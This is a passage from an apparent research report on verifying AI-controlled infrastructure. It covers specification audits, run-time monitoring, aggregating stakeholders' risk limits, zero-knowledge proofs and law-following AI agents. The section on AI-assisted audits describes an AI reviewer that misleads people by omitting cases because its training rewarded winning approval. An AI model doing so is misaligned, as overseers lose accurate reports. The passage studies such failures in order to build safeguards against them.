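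The experiments provide little evidence that plain-language versions help people check specifications. Siu and colleagues also presented their specifications as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but neither format made them significantly more accurate than the raw formulas. Kaufman and colleagues tested AI-written explanations of the assertions and found no overall benefit, even from exact ones. When an explanation left out a condition, people were right 54% of the time, significantly less often than with an exact explanation. They were also more confident than people who had no explanation.

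A translator that has seen the operator's original sentence may add an "always" that the formula lacks. It would be safer to use an AI that sees only the formula, and to pair its translation with an example run in which the formula's literal meaning leads to a surprising result.

### Mutation

In a mutation test, software makes a small deliberate change and checks whether the result changes. Suppose it replaces "shutdown" in the tank's requirement with something impossible, so that the new formula can hold only if the alarm never sounds. If the system still passes, it passed the original requirement vacuously. Software can run this test on any requirement of the form "if this happens, then that must follow".

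Changing a number in the specification shows how much slack there is. If the system still passes with a deadline of five seconds instead of ten, the operator may adopt the stricter limit.

Lahiri describes a complementary test that alters a program's outputs and leaves the specification alone. A specification is **sound** if it accepts every correct example. Its **completeness** is the share of altered, incorrect outputs that it rejects. One AI-written specification for the shared-elements problem required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". The corrected version also requires every shared element to be in the result. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct output is [2, 3], and four altered outputs show the difference:

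| Altered output | Fault | "Strong" version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Both elements missing | Accepted | Rejected |
| [2] | One element missing | Accepted | Rejected |
| [2, 3, 4] | Contains an element that is not shared | Rejected | Rejected |
| [2, 2, 3] | Repeats an element | Rejected | Rejected |
| **Completeness** | | **50%** | **100%** |

A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the "strong" version, just as an alarm that never sounds satisfies the tank's requirement. Across the evaluation, automated tests of this kind found three specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two with inconsistencies from copying and pasting.

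The score depends on which faults the software introduces. Lahiri argues that these should resemble mistakes people and AI really make, and names this as one of the hard parts. Most of the evidence comes from short, self-contained functions, but what counts as a wrong output is less clear for a grid or a supply chain. Mutation also cannot supply a requirement nobody wrote, so small changes to the alarm rule would never produce the pressure rule.

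### Monitoring at run time

Run-time monitoring compares the world model with what happens, whereas the other aids compare a specification with what people want. Monitoring can therefore reveal false assumptions that everyone shared. If the tank's valve closes in two to four seconds in the model but a sensor records six, the model is wrong, and every certificate that relies on it may be wrong too.

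A monitor can detect far fewer errors when the model is vague. If the modeller had allowed anything up to a minute for the valve, six seconds would have raised no alarm. The probabilities of rare events are also hard to check. In the grid example, the model assigned large disturbances a one in a billion chance of occurring in any second. If the true rate were ten times higher, there would still be about a 73% chance of seeing none in a year.

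Monitors can also check the specification itself, but only if a finite series of observations can show a breach. No monitor could report a breach of the tank's original requirement, because a shutdown might still come ten years after an alarm. With the deadline, the monitor can report a breach after ten seconds.

That may be too late to prevent an accident, so researchers are developing monitors that predict breaches. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses a score that measures the margin by which a run satisfies its specification. If the pressure must stay below 10 bar and peaks at 9.2, the margin is 0.8 bar. A shrinking margin gives some warning of a breach.

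Monitoring cannot show whether ten seconds was the right deadline. If the tank can burst in eight seconds, every measurement before the accident might be consistent with both the model and the specification. Monitoring is still the only one of these aids that provides new evidence about the world after people have signed off the model.

### When an AI helps with the audit

An AI can search for strange cases far faster than a person, but if it also wrote the specification, it may repeat its own misunderstanding. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. An AI that assumes the first meaning could write a program, a specification, tests and an explanation that all agree with one another, even if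 the user meant the second.

Cunha and Macedo's result may not hold for specifications written by an AI. GPT-5's examples caught mistakes that people had made, and an AI is unlikely to share a student's confusion about whether professors can be students. GPT-5 might do worse at finding errors in a specification it had written itself.

Running one AI reviewer several times does not make the reviews independent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments in which AI models looked, without a specification, for bugs planted in short functions. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and how much the bug relied on specialist conventions. For one function, the model criticised the same harmless assumption in all five runs, overlooked the real bug and declared the code correct. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of missing an error,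 all five would miss it about 3% of the time, but if they shared a blind spot, the figure could be close to 50%. Using models from different families should help, though models trained on similar text may still share blind spots.

More capable models may not remove the problem. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a requirement together with a program that violated it. Verification against a faithful specification should fail and expose the fault. The tools accepted the stronger models' specifications more often, but this did not necessarily make those specifications consistent with the requirement. An AI that sees the system while writing the specification might also mistake the system's faults for intended behaviour.

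The risk depends on what the AI is asked to produce. If it claims to have found a run in which the alarm sounds and no shutdown follows, a small program can confirm that the run is possible and breaks the rule, without anyone having to trust the AI. If the AI only says that the specification is fine, it gives the program nothing to check. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests in which language models were useful for flagging suspicious specifications but unreliable as final judges.

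Even then, an AI that chooses which cases to show can mislead people by leaving some out, either because it overlooks them or because its training rewarded it for winning approval. Some cases should therefore be chosen automatically, for example by running the vacuity test on every rule. People could also write down what they expect in a few cases before they see the AI's suggestions.

The programme could measure how well its audits work by planting errors. Suppose a team plants 20 errors in a batch of specifications, and reviewers working with AI assistants find 10 of them along with 7 real ones. If the real errors are about as hard to find as the planted ones, roughly 7 more remain. The true number may well be higher, because the team can only plant the kinds of error it has already thought of.

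## Combining conflicting views on acceptable risk

Audits can show whether a specification matches what its author meant, but the people a system affects may want different things. A hospital may want a much lower risk of power cuts than a factory that pays for most of the electricity. Someone has to combine their views into one specification before a proof checker can use it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls disagreement about how AI systems should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but adds that people often accept procedures such as voting for managing it.

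### The value choices in a specification

The grid specification at the start of this report allowed a one in 10,000 chance per day that the frequency leaves its band, or about 3.6% a year. The proposed controller had a bound of 86,400 in a billion per day, or about 3.1% a year. If the people who depend on the grid accept no more than 2% a year, this certificate is not good enough. The time unit may influence what people accept, because one in 10,000 per day sounds safer than 3.6% a year.

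Besides setting the limit, someone has to choose which harms to list. The grid specification covers only frequency, so a controller could meet it by cutting off whole districts whenever demand is high. Someone also has to choose whose harms count. A rule that limits the number of homes without power treats a home with a medical ventilator the same as an empty holiday flat.

A single limit may be too crude when accidents vary in size. In its 2024 call for the sociotechnical strand, ARIA asked for ways to elicit societal risk curves, which the nuclear and aviation industries already use. Such a curve shows how often people would tolerate accidents that kill at least a given number of people. A hundred accidents with one death each cause the same number of deaths as one accident with a hundred, but a curve lets people set a stricter limit on the large accident.

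### Five groups and one limit

Suppose five groups state the yearly risk of grid failure they would accept, and their answers are 1, 1, 2, 5 and 10%. The table shows the limit under three simple rules and what happens if the last group exaggerates.

| Rule | Honest reports | Last group reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1% | 1% |
| Median | 2% | 2% |
| Mean | 3.8% | 11.8% |

The minimum gives every group a veto over higher risk, which could make the grid very expensive. The mean rewards exaggeration. If the last group wants a limit of 10%, it can get one by reporting 41%. The median is the highest limit that most groups accept, since three accept 2% but only two accept 5%.

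The median resists this kind of misreporting when preferences are **single-peaked**, meaning that each group has a favourite limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it in either direction. A group may dislike a very low limit because a more reliable grid costs more. The group that wants 5% is already above the median, so reporting a higher number doesn't change the median. If it reports 1% instead, the median falls to 1%, which is further from what it wants.

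Preferences are not always single-peaked. Suppose the last group runs hospitals. The hospitals like 10% best, because electricity is cheap and they can buy their own generators. Their second choice is 1%, where they need no generators. They like 2% least, because they pay for a reliable grid and still need generators. An honest report of 10% leaves the median at 2%, but a false report of 1% lowers it to 1%, so the hospitals gain by lying.

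The median also ignores unequal exposure to harm. Even if the two groups that accept only 1% would suffer 60% of the harm from a failure, the median is still 2%. Weighting each group by its share of the harm would move the median to 1%. But someone would have to estimate those shares and decide that exposure matters more than the number of people in each group or how much they pay.

Choosing the rule is therefore another value judgement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report who defines a safety boundary and whether it suppresses the views of some populations more than others.

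### Majority votes that contradict one another

Most specifications contain several linked conditions, and voting on each one separately can fail even when everybody votes honestly and consistently. Suppose three panels vote on these rules for a local grid:

- The grid must shut down after every alarm.
- The hospital must never lose power.
- The operator must build a separate supply for the hospital.

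All three panels understand that the first two rules together make the third necessary.

| | Shut down after every alarm | Hospital never loses power | Separate supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Panel B | Yes | No | No |
| Panel C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Panel A is willing to pay for the extra supply. Panel B would let the hospital lose power in an emergency, and Panel C would keep the grid running through some alarms. Each position is consistent, but taking the majority view on each question produces a specification that requires both a shutdown and an uninterrupted supply, and rules out paying for the equipment that makes both possible. If an alarm can ever sound, no controller can meet this specification.

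*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) cites this kind of inconsistency as a reason for AI developers to learn from **social choice theory**, the study of how to combine individual preferences and judgements into collective decisions. An SMT solver can detect the contradiction but cannot determine which condition to drop. The panels could vote only on the first two rules and let the third follow, but two of the three panels would oppose the resulting supply. If they voted on complete packages, each package would get one vote.

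### Rules for withholding consent

Markus Brill leads one of the six sociotechnical projects that ARIA funds. It uses social choice theory to combine people's safety preferences. The project's most developed result is a set of rules for *collective consent*, which *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) defines as the question of which options a society should permit. One of the paper's examples is deciding which actions an automated energy grid may take without human approval.

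Each person ranks the options and says which are acceptable. The rules can then permit any number of options, including all or none. Dong and colleagues give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it puts a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a decisively better option exists.

A simple majority threshold deals with the first reason but not the second. To protect minorities, the team adapted the older proportional veto to create the **disapproval veto core**. Under this rule, a group that makes up a share *s* of the population can block an option if its members all find it unacceptable and all prefer more than 1 − *s* of the options to it. The smaller the group, the lower its members must rank the option. For example, a group of 30% can block an option its members all find unacceptable if they all prefer more than 70% of the options to it.

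This rule can permit options that most people reject if the objectors don't agree on which alternatives are better. The **approval-weighted veto core** corrects this by dividing the number of objectors in a group by the number of people who approve of the option, rather than by the whole population. A group therefore has more power to block an option that has few supporters.

To see the difference, suppose 100 residents consider 20 plans for running a grid. One group finds all 20 unacceptable and ranks them in the same order, while everyone else accepts them all. The table shows how many plans the group can block.

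| Size of the group | Majority threshold | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 45 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| 51 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

With 30 objectors and 70 supporters, for example, the ratio is 30/70, or about 43%. The objectors can block a plan if they all prefer more than 57% of the plans to it. With 20 plans, that means at least 12, so they can block the eight plans they like least.

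For the third reason, the team compares the remaining options in pairs. If everyone accepts at least one of them, this last step removes every option that somebody rejects.

The team tested these rules on one synthetic dataset and four drawn from political surveys, a survey of 301 people about who should receive donated kidneys, moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, and people's rankings of AI answers to ethical questions. In 50 of the 319 cases about AI answers and 37 of the 60 kidney cases, the majority threshold permitted an option that a minority could have blocked under the disapproval veto core. The disapproval veto core permitted at least one option without majority support in every political, kidney and self-driving case. The approval-weighted version avoided both problems in all five datasets.

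These tests show that the faults predicted by the theory occur with realistic opinions, not only in contrived examples. But the team reused existing data instead of running a trial in which people set a safety limit. In the kidney data, it also had to infer from a score which recipients each person found acceptable.

The strongest argument for this approach is that anyone can check how a decision was reached. For every option that the veto rules exclude, software can identify a group that blocked it. A computer can also apply the rules quickly to a finite list of options, so the backend could offer them as a ready-made function, as ARIA wanted. Dong and colleagues have not worked out how to compute the complete permitted set when options vary continuously. They also assume that people report their views truthfully, although a group might gain blocking power by pretending to find more options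 unacceptable.

Other objections concern choices made before the calculation. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view for an AI to follow. Designers first have to decide whose views to include and how to measure them, and both decisions can change the result. Whoever lists the options also has power over the result. In the grid example, adding several nearly identical plans that the minority likes would let the minority block more of the other plans.

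The wording and presentation of a question can also influence people's answers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* shows a ballot from the sham 1938 referendum on Germany's annexation of Austria, with a larger circle for "yes" than for "no". An interface for collecting views on risk could accidentally favour one answer in a similar way, for instance by showing a proposed limit as the default.

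### Mixing options to satisfy everyone

Sometimes no single option is acceptable to everyone, but a lottery over several options is. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) study how to find such a lottery when stakeholders only say whether they accept each proposal. Yes-or-no answers are useful because a company may be unwilling or unable to state its exact requirements. Goldberg is a member of Brill's team.

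In a follow-up, Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, give the example of a developer with two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts but refuses 15% of harmless requests. The permissive version gives harmful replies to 0.9% and refuses 3%. A safety team allows at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a customer allows at most 10% refusals. Neither version meets both limits, but sending 55% of conversations to the cautious one does:

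- Harmful replies: 0.55 × 0.1% + 0.45 × 0.9% = 0.46%
- Refusals: 0.55 × 15% + 0.45 × 3% = 9.6%

The developer can find each stakeholder's limit by repeatedly halving the range. If the customer accepts a share of 50% and rejects 75%, the next proposal is 62.5%. About seven questions locate the limit to within one percentage point. The search takes longer with more options, but Choo and colleagues' method reduces the number of questions by working out a stakeholder's limit only when that stakeholder rejects the current proposal. If no mixture satisfies everyone, the method proves this, so the developer knows to look for better options rather than another mixture.

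Suppose a regulator now limits harmful replies to 0.3%. At least 75% of conversations then have to go to the cautious version, but the customer's limit allows at most 58%, so no mixture satisfies everyone. Teh and Goldberg propose to minimise the stakeholders' violations. A stakeholder's violation is how far the mixture is from one that they would accept. A setting determines how much extra weight large violations get. If they get any, the best mixture in this example sends two-thirds of conversations to the cautious version, which results in about 0.37% harmful replies and 11% refusals.

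This compromise treats breaches of the regulator's safety limit and the customer's convenience limit as equally serious if they are equally far from acceptable mixtures. The developer can give stakeholders different weights, but choosing the weights is again a value judgement. If the regulator's limit is law, the developer cannot use this compromise.

Mixtures suit limits on average rates, such as harmful replies per thousand prompts. They do not help with a rule that something must never happen, because a mixture breaks such a rule if any version in it does. Teh and Goldberg tested their method only on synthetic data, and most of their results assume that stakeholders answer without error. That assumption is reasonable for an automated test with a fixed pass mark, but less so for people who are unsure what they would accept.

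The team's other work includes *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026), which studies two methods of training AI on human preferences as if they were voting systems.

### Discussing the limit before setting it

These methods all take people's views as given, but few people have a considered opinion about the yearly failure risk of a power grid. Aviv Ovadya, who leads the AI & Democracy Foundation, favours representative deliberation, in which a group chosen to resemble the public learns about and discusses an issue before making recommendations. Citizens' assemblies are the best-known form. According to the foundation's *Adoption*, its work for the programme includes designing deliberative processes that define formal safety specifications and coordinating how people carry them out.

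If the members of the three panels had met, they would probably have noticed that they were asking for an uninterrupted hospital supply without paying for one. Members could also explain who would suffer most in a failure, which the median leaves out. Discussion might even make the median harder to manipulate, if it led people to see the issue as a single scale from cautious and expensive to risky and cheap.

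Another argument for using randomly chosen citizens is that they usually have no career or business at stake, whereas a developer profits from a loose limit and a politician may want to avoid blame. AI & Democracy Foundation's *Why focus on deliberative processes?* presents deliberative processes as most valuable where decisions involve trade-offs between values, the affected public is large and diverse, and mistakes are costly. The choice of a safety limit for critical infrastructure fits that description quite well. Ovadya's team has designed or led more than 30 intensive deliberations for governments and public utilities.

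The foundation has published a sample guide for organisations that want to commission a deliberation. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024), an earlier framework from Ovadya and colleagues, offers a scale for judging how mature an organisation's collective decision-making about AI is. But the foundation does not appear to have published a trial in which participants wrote or approved a formal safety specification, and it acknowledges that current practice falls short of deliberation's promise.

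Trials elsewhere give some idea of what is feasible. In May and June 2025, Nesta, a British innovation charity, held 18 workshops over two weeks in which 144 people from across the UK assessed Consult, a government AI tool that analyses responses to public consultations. Half of the workshops were online and the rest were in Manchester, Newcastle and London. Nesta's *Public AI Assurance* reports that 281 people took part in 36 workshops across this pilot and a second one, which assessed a tool that reduces paperwork for social workers. Each pilot produced an advisory label that summarises public confidence in the tool and recommends how to address people's concerns. These labels can help officials decide whether to buy a tool, but they are not in a form that a proof checker can use.

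An earlier trial came closer to changing how an AI behaves. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited the public to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley* reports that Anthropic merged overlapping statements into 75 principles and trained an experimental version of its model Claude on them. The principles were in ordinary prose, and training a model on them does not prove that it follows them. The organisers screened participants to avoid off-topic statements, which raised doubts about how representative the group was.

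Even a random selection can miss the people with the most to lose. If 2% of the population depends on electrical medical equipment at home, a random assembly of 50 people has about a 36% chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve places for such people, but they then have to decide which groups deserve them.

An assembly's conclusions may also not represent the wider public, because its members have spent days learning about the grid and may end up with views that most people do not share. Ammann's test of success for the strand is whether specifications reflect something close to what affected publics "would endorse on reflection". An assembly is a reasonable way to estimate that, but the public has not done the reflecting and may not accept the answer. Running two separate assemblies on the same question would at least show how much the result depends on who attended and how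 the organisers presented the evidence.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* is more sceptical of random selection and deliberation. It argues that they address only one part of democracy and have often failed to deliver in practice. Its main example is President Macron's assemblies in France. An assembly that sets a limit for a grid would need some assurance that the operator or regulator will act on that limit.

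### Recording the reasons behind a limit

Two groups may both accept a yearly risk of 2% for different reasons. One may be worried about patients at home, and the other about the cost of lost production. If the operator later offers every patient a free battery, the first group might accept a higher risk, but the second would not. A specification that contains only the 2% figure would not show this difference.

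The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit, wants formal models to include such reasons. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe lead its project. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that utility functions, lists of preferences and unstructured text represent values poorly because they do not separate lasting values from passing wishes and are poorly suited to representing goods that people can only enjoy together. The paper proposes **thick models of value**, which add enough structure for an AI to make these distinctions and apply people's values in situations they never discussed.

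The paper also argues that aligning an AI with its operator is not enough. A grid controller could serve its owner perfectly by directing every power cut to the districts least likely to complain. The institutions that deploy an AI therefore also need to be aligned with people's values. The paper applies its approach to negotiation, markets and democratic regulation as well as to AI systems.

This is the most ambitious of the three projects. Its strongest argument is that world models will always leave out some situations. An AI that knows why people set a limit is more likely to notice when the limit no longer serves its purpose. It could then ask them to reconsider, much as Specula's agents had to cite evidence before revising an invariant.

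The institute does not appear to have published a trial in which people used such a model to set a safety limit, and whether values can be formalised at all is still in dispute. A computer can check whether a controller keeps the hospital's power on, but it can check whether the controller treats patients with dignity only after someone defines dignity in terms of things the world model contains. People who agree on the word may disagree about that definition. A system can also meet a poor definition while defeating its purpose, as in the example of the tank whose alarm never sounded. A partial solution would be to use the richer model to help people choose and revise limits, but keep it out of the specification that the checker uses.

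### From a decision to a rule that software can check

None of the three projects appears to have published a specification that people chose through its process and that a proof checker can use. The wider field has the same gap. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that translating human intent into something a machine can check is not yet a recognisable engineering discipline, although the essay describes a prototype.

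Even a clear decision takes several steps to formalise. If an assembly settles on a failure risk of 2% a year, an engineer might convert this to about one in 18,000 per day, assuming the risk is the same every day. Someone then has to define failure, which could mean that the frequency leaves its band for a second or that a million homes lose power for an hour. The assembly may have had only one of these in mind. Its members would have to approve the formal version, preferably by judging example runs, since people often misread formulas.

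Brill's project is the closest to producing something a checker could use, because its methods can return a definite list of options. A grid operator could ask a representative group to vote on 20 emergency actions, apply the approval-weighted veto core, and allow the controller to choose only from the actions that remain. A checker could then prove that the controller never takes any other action. Each action would still need a precise description that participants understood when they voted. For example, they might accept "reduce supply to the northern district" without realising that the reduction could last all night.

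## Legal duties, accountable institutions and confidential proofs

Once people have agreed on a specification, a company can try to prove that its product meets it. The proof has little effect until someone outside the company is willing to act on it. Suppose a vendor sells a controller for the pressurised tank described earlier, and a safety regulator has to decide whether factories may use it. The regulator took no part in building the controller or the proof, so it needs good reason to believe four things:

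- The specification and the world model suit the tanks in question.
- The proof is valid.
- The proof is about the controller that the factory runs.
- Someone will answer for the damage if any of this is wrong.

If the vendor hands over everything, the regulator can run a proof checker itself and compare the proved controller with the installed one. But the vendor may refuse, to keep the controller secret from competitors. Ammann thinks zero-knowledge proofs, confidential computing (processors that keep a program secret even from the machine's owner) and supply-chain security could help, but expects all three to need adapting.

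### A commitment to the secret controller

The vendor first publishes a **commitment**, a number calculated from the controller and a secret random value. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that nobody can work out the controller from it, and binding, meaning that the vendor cannot later pass off a different controller as the original.

The Pedersen commitment, a common type, turns a secret number *v* and a random value *r* into *g*ᵛ × *h*ʳ, where *g* and *h* are public. A toy version uses *g* = 2 and *h* = 3, and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. If the secret is 5 and the random value is 4, then 2⁵ × 3⁴ = 2,592, which leaves 16. A secret of 6 with a random value of 8 also leaves 16, so an outsider who sees 16 cannot tell which secret the vendor chose. In the toy version, a vendor who committed to 5 could find the second pair and later claim the secret was 6. Real commitments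 use such large groups of numbers that no ordinary computer could find a second pair.

At this stage the regulator knows only that the vendor has fixed on something, which could be an unsafe controller or an empty file.

### A proof about the hidden controller

A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. ARIA funds the University of Birmingham and CISPA, a German research centre for information security, to apply such proofs to AI safety. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from the Birmingham side of the project. The method keeps the system secret while the specification and the certificate are public, whereas earlier zero-knowledge tools for logic kept the proof of a public statement secret.

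Suppose the tank system has five possible states: normal, three stages of warning, and shutdown. The specification is that it never stays in warning for ever. As a certificate, the vendor publishes a **ranking function**, which gives each state a whole number that must fall at every step from a warning state. The three warning stages have ranks 3, 2 and 1, and the other two states have rank 0. A warning can therefore last at most three steps. In the simpler of the paper's two methods, the proof works as follows:

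1. Five states allow 25 possible transitions. The vendor and the regulator each use the public ranks to list those that would break the rule. There are six, such as going from the third warning stage back to the first.
2. The vendor encodes the system as a secret polynomial that equals 1 at every transition the system has and 0 at every transition it lacks, and commits to this polynomial.
3. The vendor proves that the committed polynomial equals 0 at all six forbidden transitions.
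4. The regulator checks the proof against the commitment. It does not learn which of the other 19 transitions the system has.

The list of transitions grows with the square of the number of states, so this method suits only small systems. The second method handles systems written as rules with linear conditions on whole-number variables. It turns the certificate into many claims, each stating that a particular set of inequalities has no solution. For each claim, suitable weights combine the inequalities into a contradiction, much as in the branch-and-bound certificates described earlier. The vendor proves that it knows such weights without revealing them, and the software folds thousands of these claims into one check.

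Berrang and colleagues tested both methods on a 32-core cloud server with 64 GiB of memory. The tasks came from standard communication and scheduling protocols.

| Task | States | Claims in rule method | Listing method: prove / check | Rule method: prove / check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a connection | about 390 | 260 | 2 s / 0.2 s | 1 min / 10 s |
| Requesting a network address | about 3,600 | 2,847 | 1 min / 38 s | 25 min / 3 min |
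| The same, with longer waits | about 2 million | 2,847 | Not run | 25 min / 3 min |
| Sharing a processor among four programs | about 320 | 13,746 | 0.7 s / 0.3 s | 68 min / 8 min |
| Sharing it among five programs | about 1,200 | 38,427 | 12 s / 3 s | Ran out of memory |

The times for the listing method exclude drawing up the list, which took 31 minutes for the smaller address task. The rule method took the same time for 3,600 states as for 2 million, because its time depends on the number of rules, not the number of states. A complicated scheduler with 1,200 states was therefore harder for this method than a simple protocol with 2 million states.

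These sizes are enough for some protocols and small hardware controllers. But 21 on/off switches already have about 2 million combinations. The method also does not yet handle continuous quantities or probabilities, so it could not prove the one-in-10,000 limit for the grid.

Even when a proof is valid, the public certificate can reveal part of the secret. Here, the ranks reveal that no warning lasts longer than three steps. In the extreme case, a certificate determines the whole system, and Berrang and colleagues leave the design of safer certificates as an open problem. The cryptography also needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from secret numbers and then destroys those numbers. Anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

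Secrecy undermines the regulator's first condition most. The transitions describe the tank and the controller together, so keeping them secret also hides the world model. The regulator could not check whether pressure rises as fast in the model as in a real tank. A practical version would have to publish the model of the tank and hide only the controller.

### Evidence that the factory runs the same controller

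The vendor could still prove one controller safe and install another. A secure chip can guard against this by computing a fingerprint of the software it loads and signing the result. If the vendor also proves that the fingerprint and the commitment came from the same file, the regulator can check that the machine loaded the controller that was proved safe. The regulator then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever holds its signing keys. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (Ammann, 2025) proposes privacy-preserving checks of this general kind in AI hardware to build trust and limit misuse.

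Another approach is to prove that the right controller produced each output. *TeleSparse*, by Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, deals with such proofs for hidden neural networks. The proofs are difficult to produce for large modern networks, and a tank controller that acts every second would leave little time to produce them, so a regulator might check a random sample of logged decisions afterwards. If the vendor used a different controller for 1% of decisions, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those decisions.

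Conditions can also change after approval. If a certificate shows only that an AI model treats groups fairly on a fixed set of test data, it can miss both a change in the data and deliberate cheating. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* therefore proposes certificates that cover the data a provider receives in use. *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to compliance more broadly, with financial risk audits as its case study.

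Rounding can also make an honest vendor's controller differ from the proved one. Slides by Edoardo Manino, on work with Birmingham and ARIA, describe a "dead zone" in which a neural controller can no longer correct small errors. For example, a sensor that rounds to the nearest 0.1 bar reports a deviation of 0.04 bar as zero, so the controller does nothing. The project aims to repair the theory of Lyapunov certificates so that it covers rounded numbers.

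Even perfect evidence about the software would not show that someone had connected the pressure sensor to the right tank.

### Legal duties for AI agents

Cryptography also cannot determine who is responsible for a mistake. The Institute for Law & AI works on this question with funding from the programme. Its project, led by Cullen O'Keefe, is about **law-following AI**: agents that serve their users only within the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that such agents refuse illegal orders and also refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. For example, an agent told to cut a factory's costs would refuse to disable an alarm that safety law requires.

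The law would place duties on the agents themselves, about as broad as those on people, with priority for core parts of constitutional and criminal law. It could also place duties on the people around them. The article gives sample rules:

| Person | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Developer | Must take reasonable care that the agent follows the law |
| Possessor | Must not knowingly keep an agent that does not, apart from listed exceptions |
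| Deployer | Is liable if the agent does not follow the law, even without being at fault |
| User | Is liable for knowingly using such an agent |

Courts could enforce these duties through damages or fines after an agent breaks the law. They could also cancel a contract that an agent had obtained by deception. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that these remedies are enough where the stakes are high, especially in government, because legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits. For those uses, they favour requiring agents to reach a minimum score on a test before deployment.

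Private companies face lawsuits but are usually insured, so liability makes them more careful only if insurers price the risk well or help reduce it. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) notes that insurance seems to have done little to improve cybersecurity. A certificate could help an insurer price the risk of the tank controller, at least for accidents that the controller's specification covers.

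The main argument for aligning AI with law rather than ethics is legitimacy. Elected legislatures make many laws, people broadly agree on where to find the law, and courts settle disputes about what it means. The ethical principles a company chooses for its AI lack these sources of legitimacy.

Some critics fear that duties for AI agents would distract from the companies that build them. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers would have their own duty to make agents follow the law. Other critics say that an agent with duties would need some rights, such as legal representation and appeal, before a court could judge it fairly. The workshop report accepts this but suggests that agents could have far fewer rights than people.

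*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues instead that, because AI agents are software, the law on human agents should serve as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet rather than apply to them directly. This approach fits the programme's tools better because engineers can turn at least some of the listed harms into a specification. By contrast, a minimum score on a legal test shows how an agent behaved in the test cases but does not prove how it will behave in others.

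### Why "reasonable care" resists formal encoding

Many laws require reasonable care without defining it. Legal scholars often favour an economic test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent and could be written in one line of code. Suppose a second relief valve would cost a factory £10,000 a year and remove a one in 100 yearly chance of a £2 million accident. The valve would prevent an expected £20,000 of harm a year, which is more than it costs, so the factory should fit it.

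According to the workshop report, however, jurors give much more weight to whether other people usually take the precaution. If no similar factory has a second valve, a jury might excuse the owner. A specification based on the economic test would then predict the wrong verdict. One based on custom would need up-to-date information about other factories, and someone would have to decide which ones count as similar.

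The laws of war contain even harder cases. An attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with its "military advantage". According to a German statement quoted at the workshop, this advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that nobody has to translate the law into code. Older proposals for automated compliance assumed that computers could not interpret ordinary legal language, but language models now can. In law school exams, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. An agent could predict how a court would rule and act accordingly, provided it ignored the possibility of bribing the judge or hiding evidence. But some rules that bind governments hardly ever reach a court, and predicting a ruling does not prove that an action is lawful.

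Partial formalisation is a compromise in which software could check the structure of a legal argument and leave a person or an AI to judge whether a particular precaution was reasonable. Researchers have drawn graphs of legal arguments that show which facts and claims support each conclusion, for example in US trade secret law and the European right to a fair trial.

Lawmakers could also replace the vague standard with a measurable one. One proposal would treat an AI as unreasonable if it causes injuries more often than the average for all humans and AIs doing the same work. Suppose people run half of all tanks and have four accidents a year per 1,000 tanks, while AI runs the other half and has two. The average is three, so a controller with a rate of 2.5 passes. If AI later runs 90% of tanks, the average falls to 2.2 and the same controller fails. A specification could include this limit,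 but the regulator would have to keep updating it, and certificates issued under an old limit might not satisfy the new one.

Some rules are easy to encode but unwise to enforce without exception. People often resent automatic enforcement even of traffic laws they support, and legislators may have written a rule expecting officials to enforce it selectively. A controller proved to follow a rule cannot break it, even in an emergency nobody foresaw. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that law-following agents should probably be able to break some laws occasionally. Someone has to write those exceptions into a formal specification in advance.

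### AI in the governance of AI research

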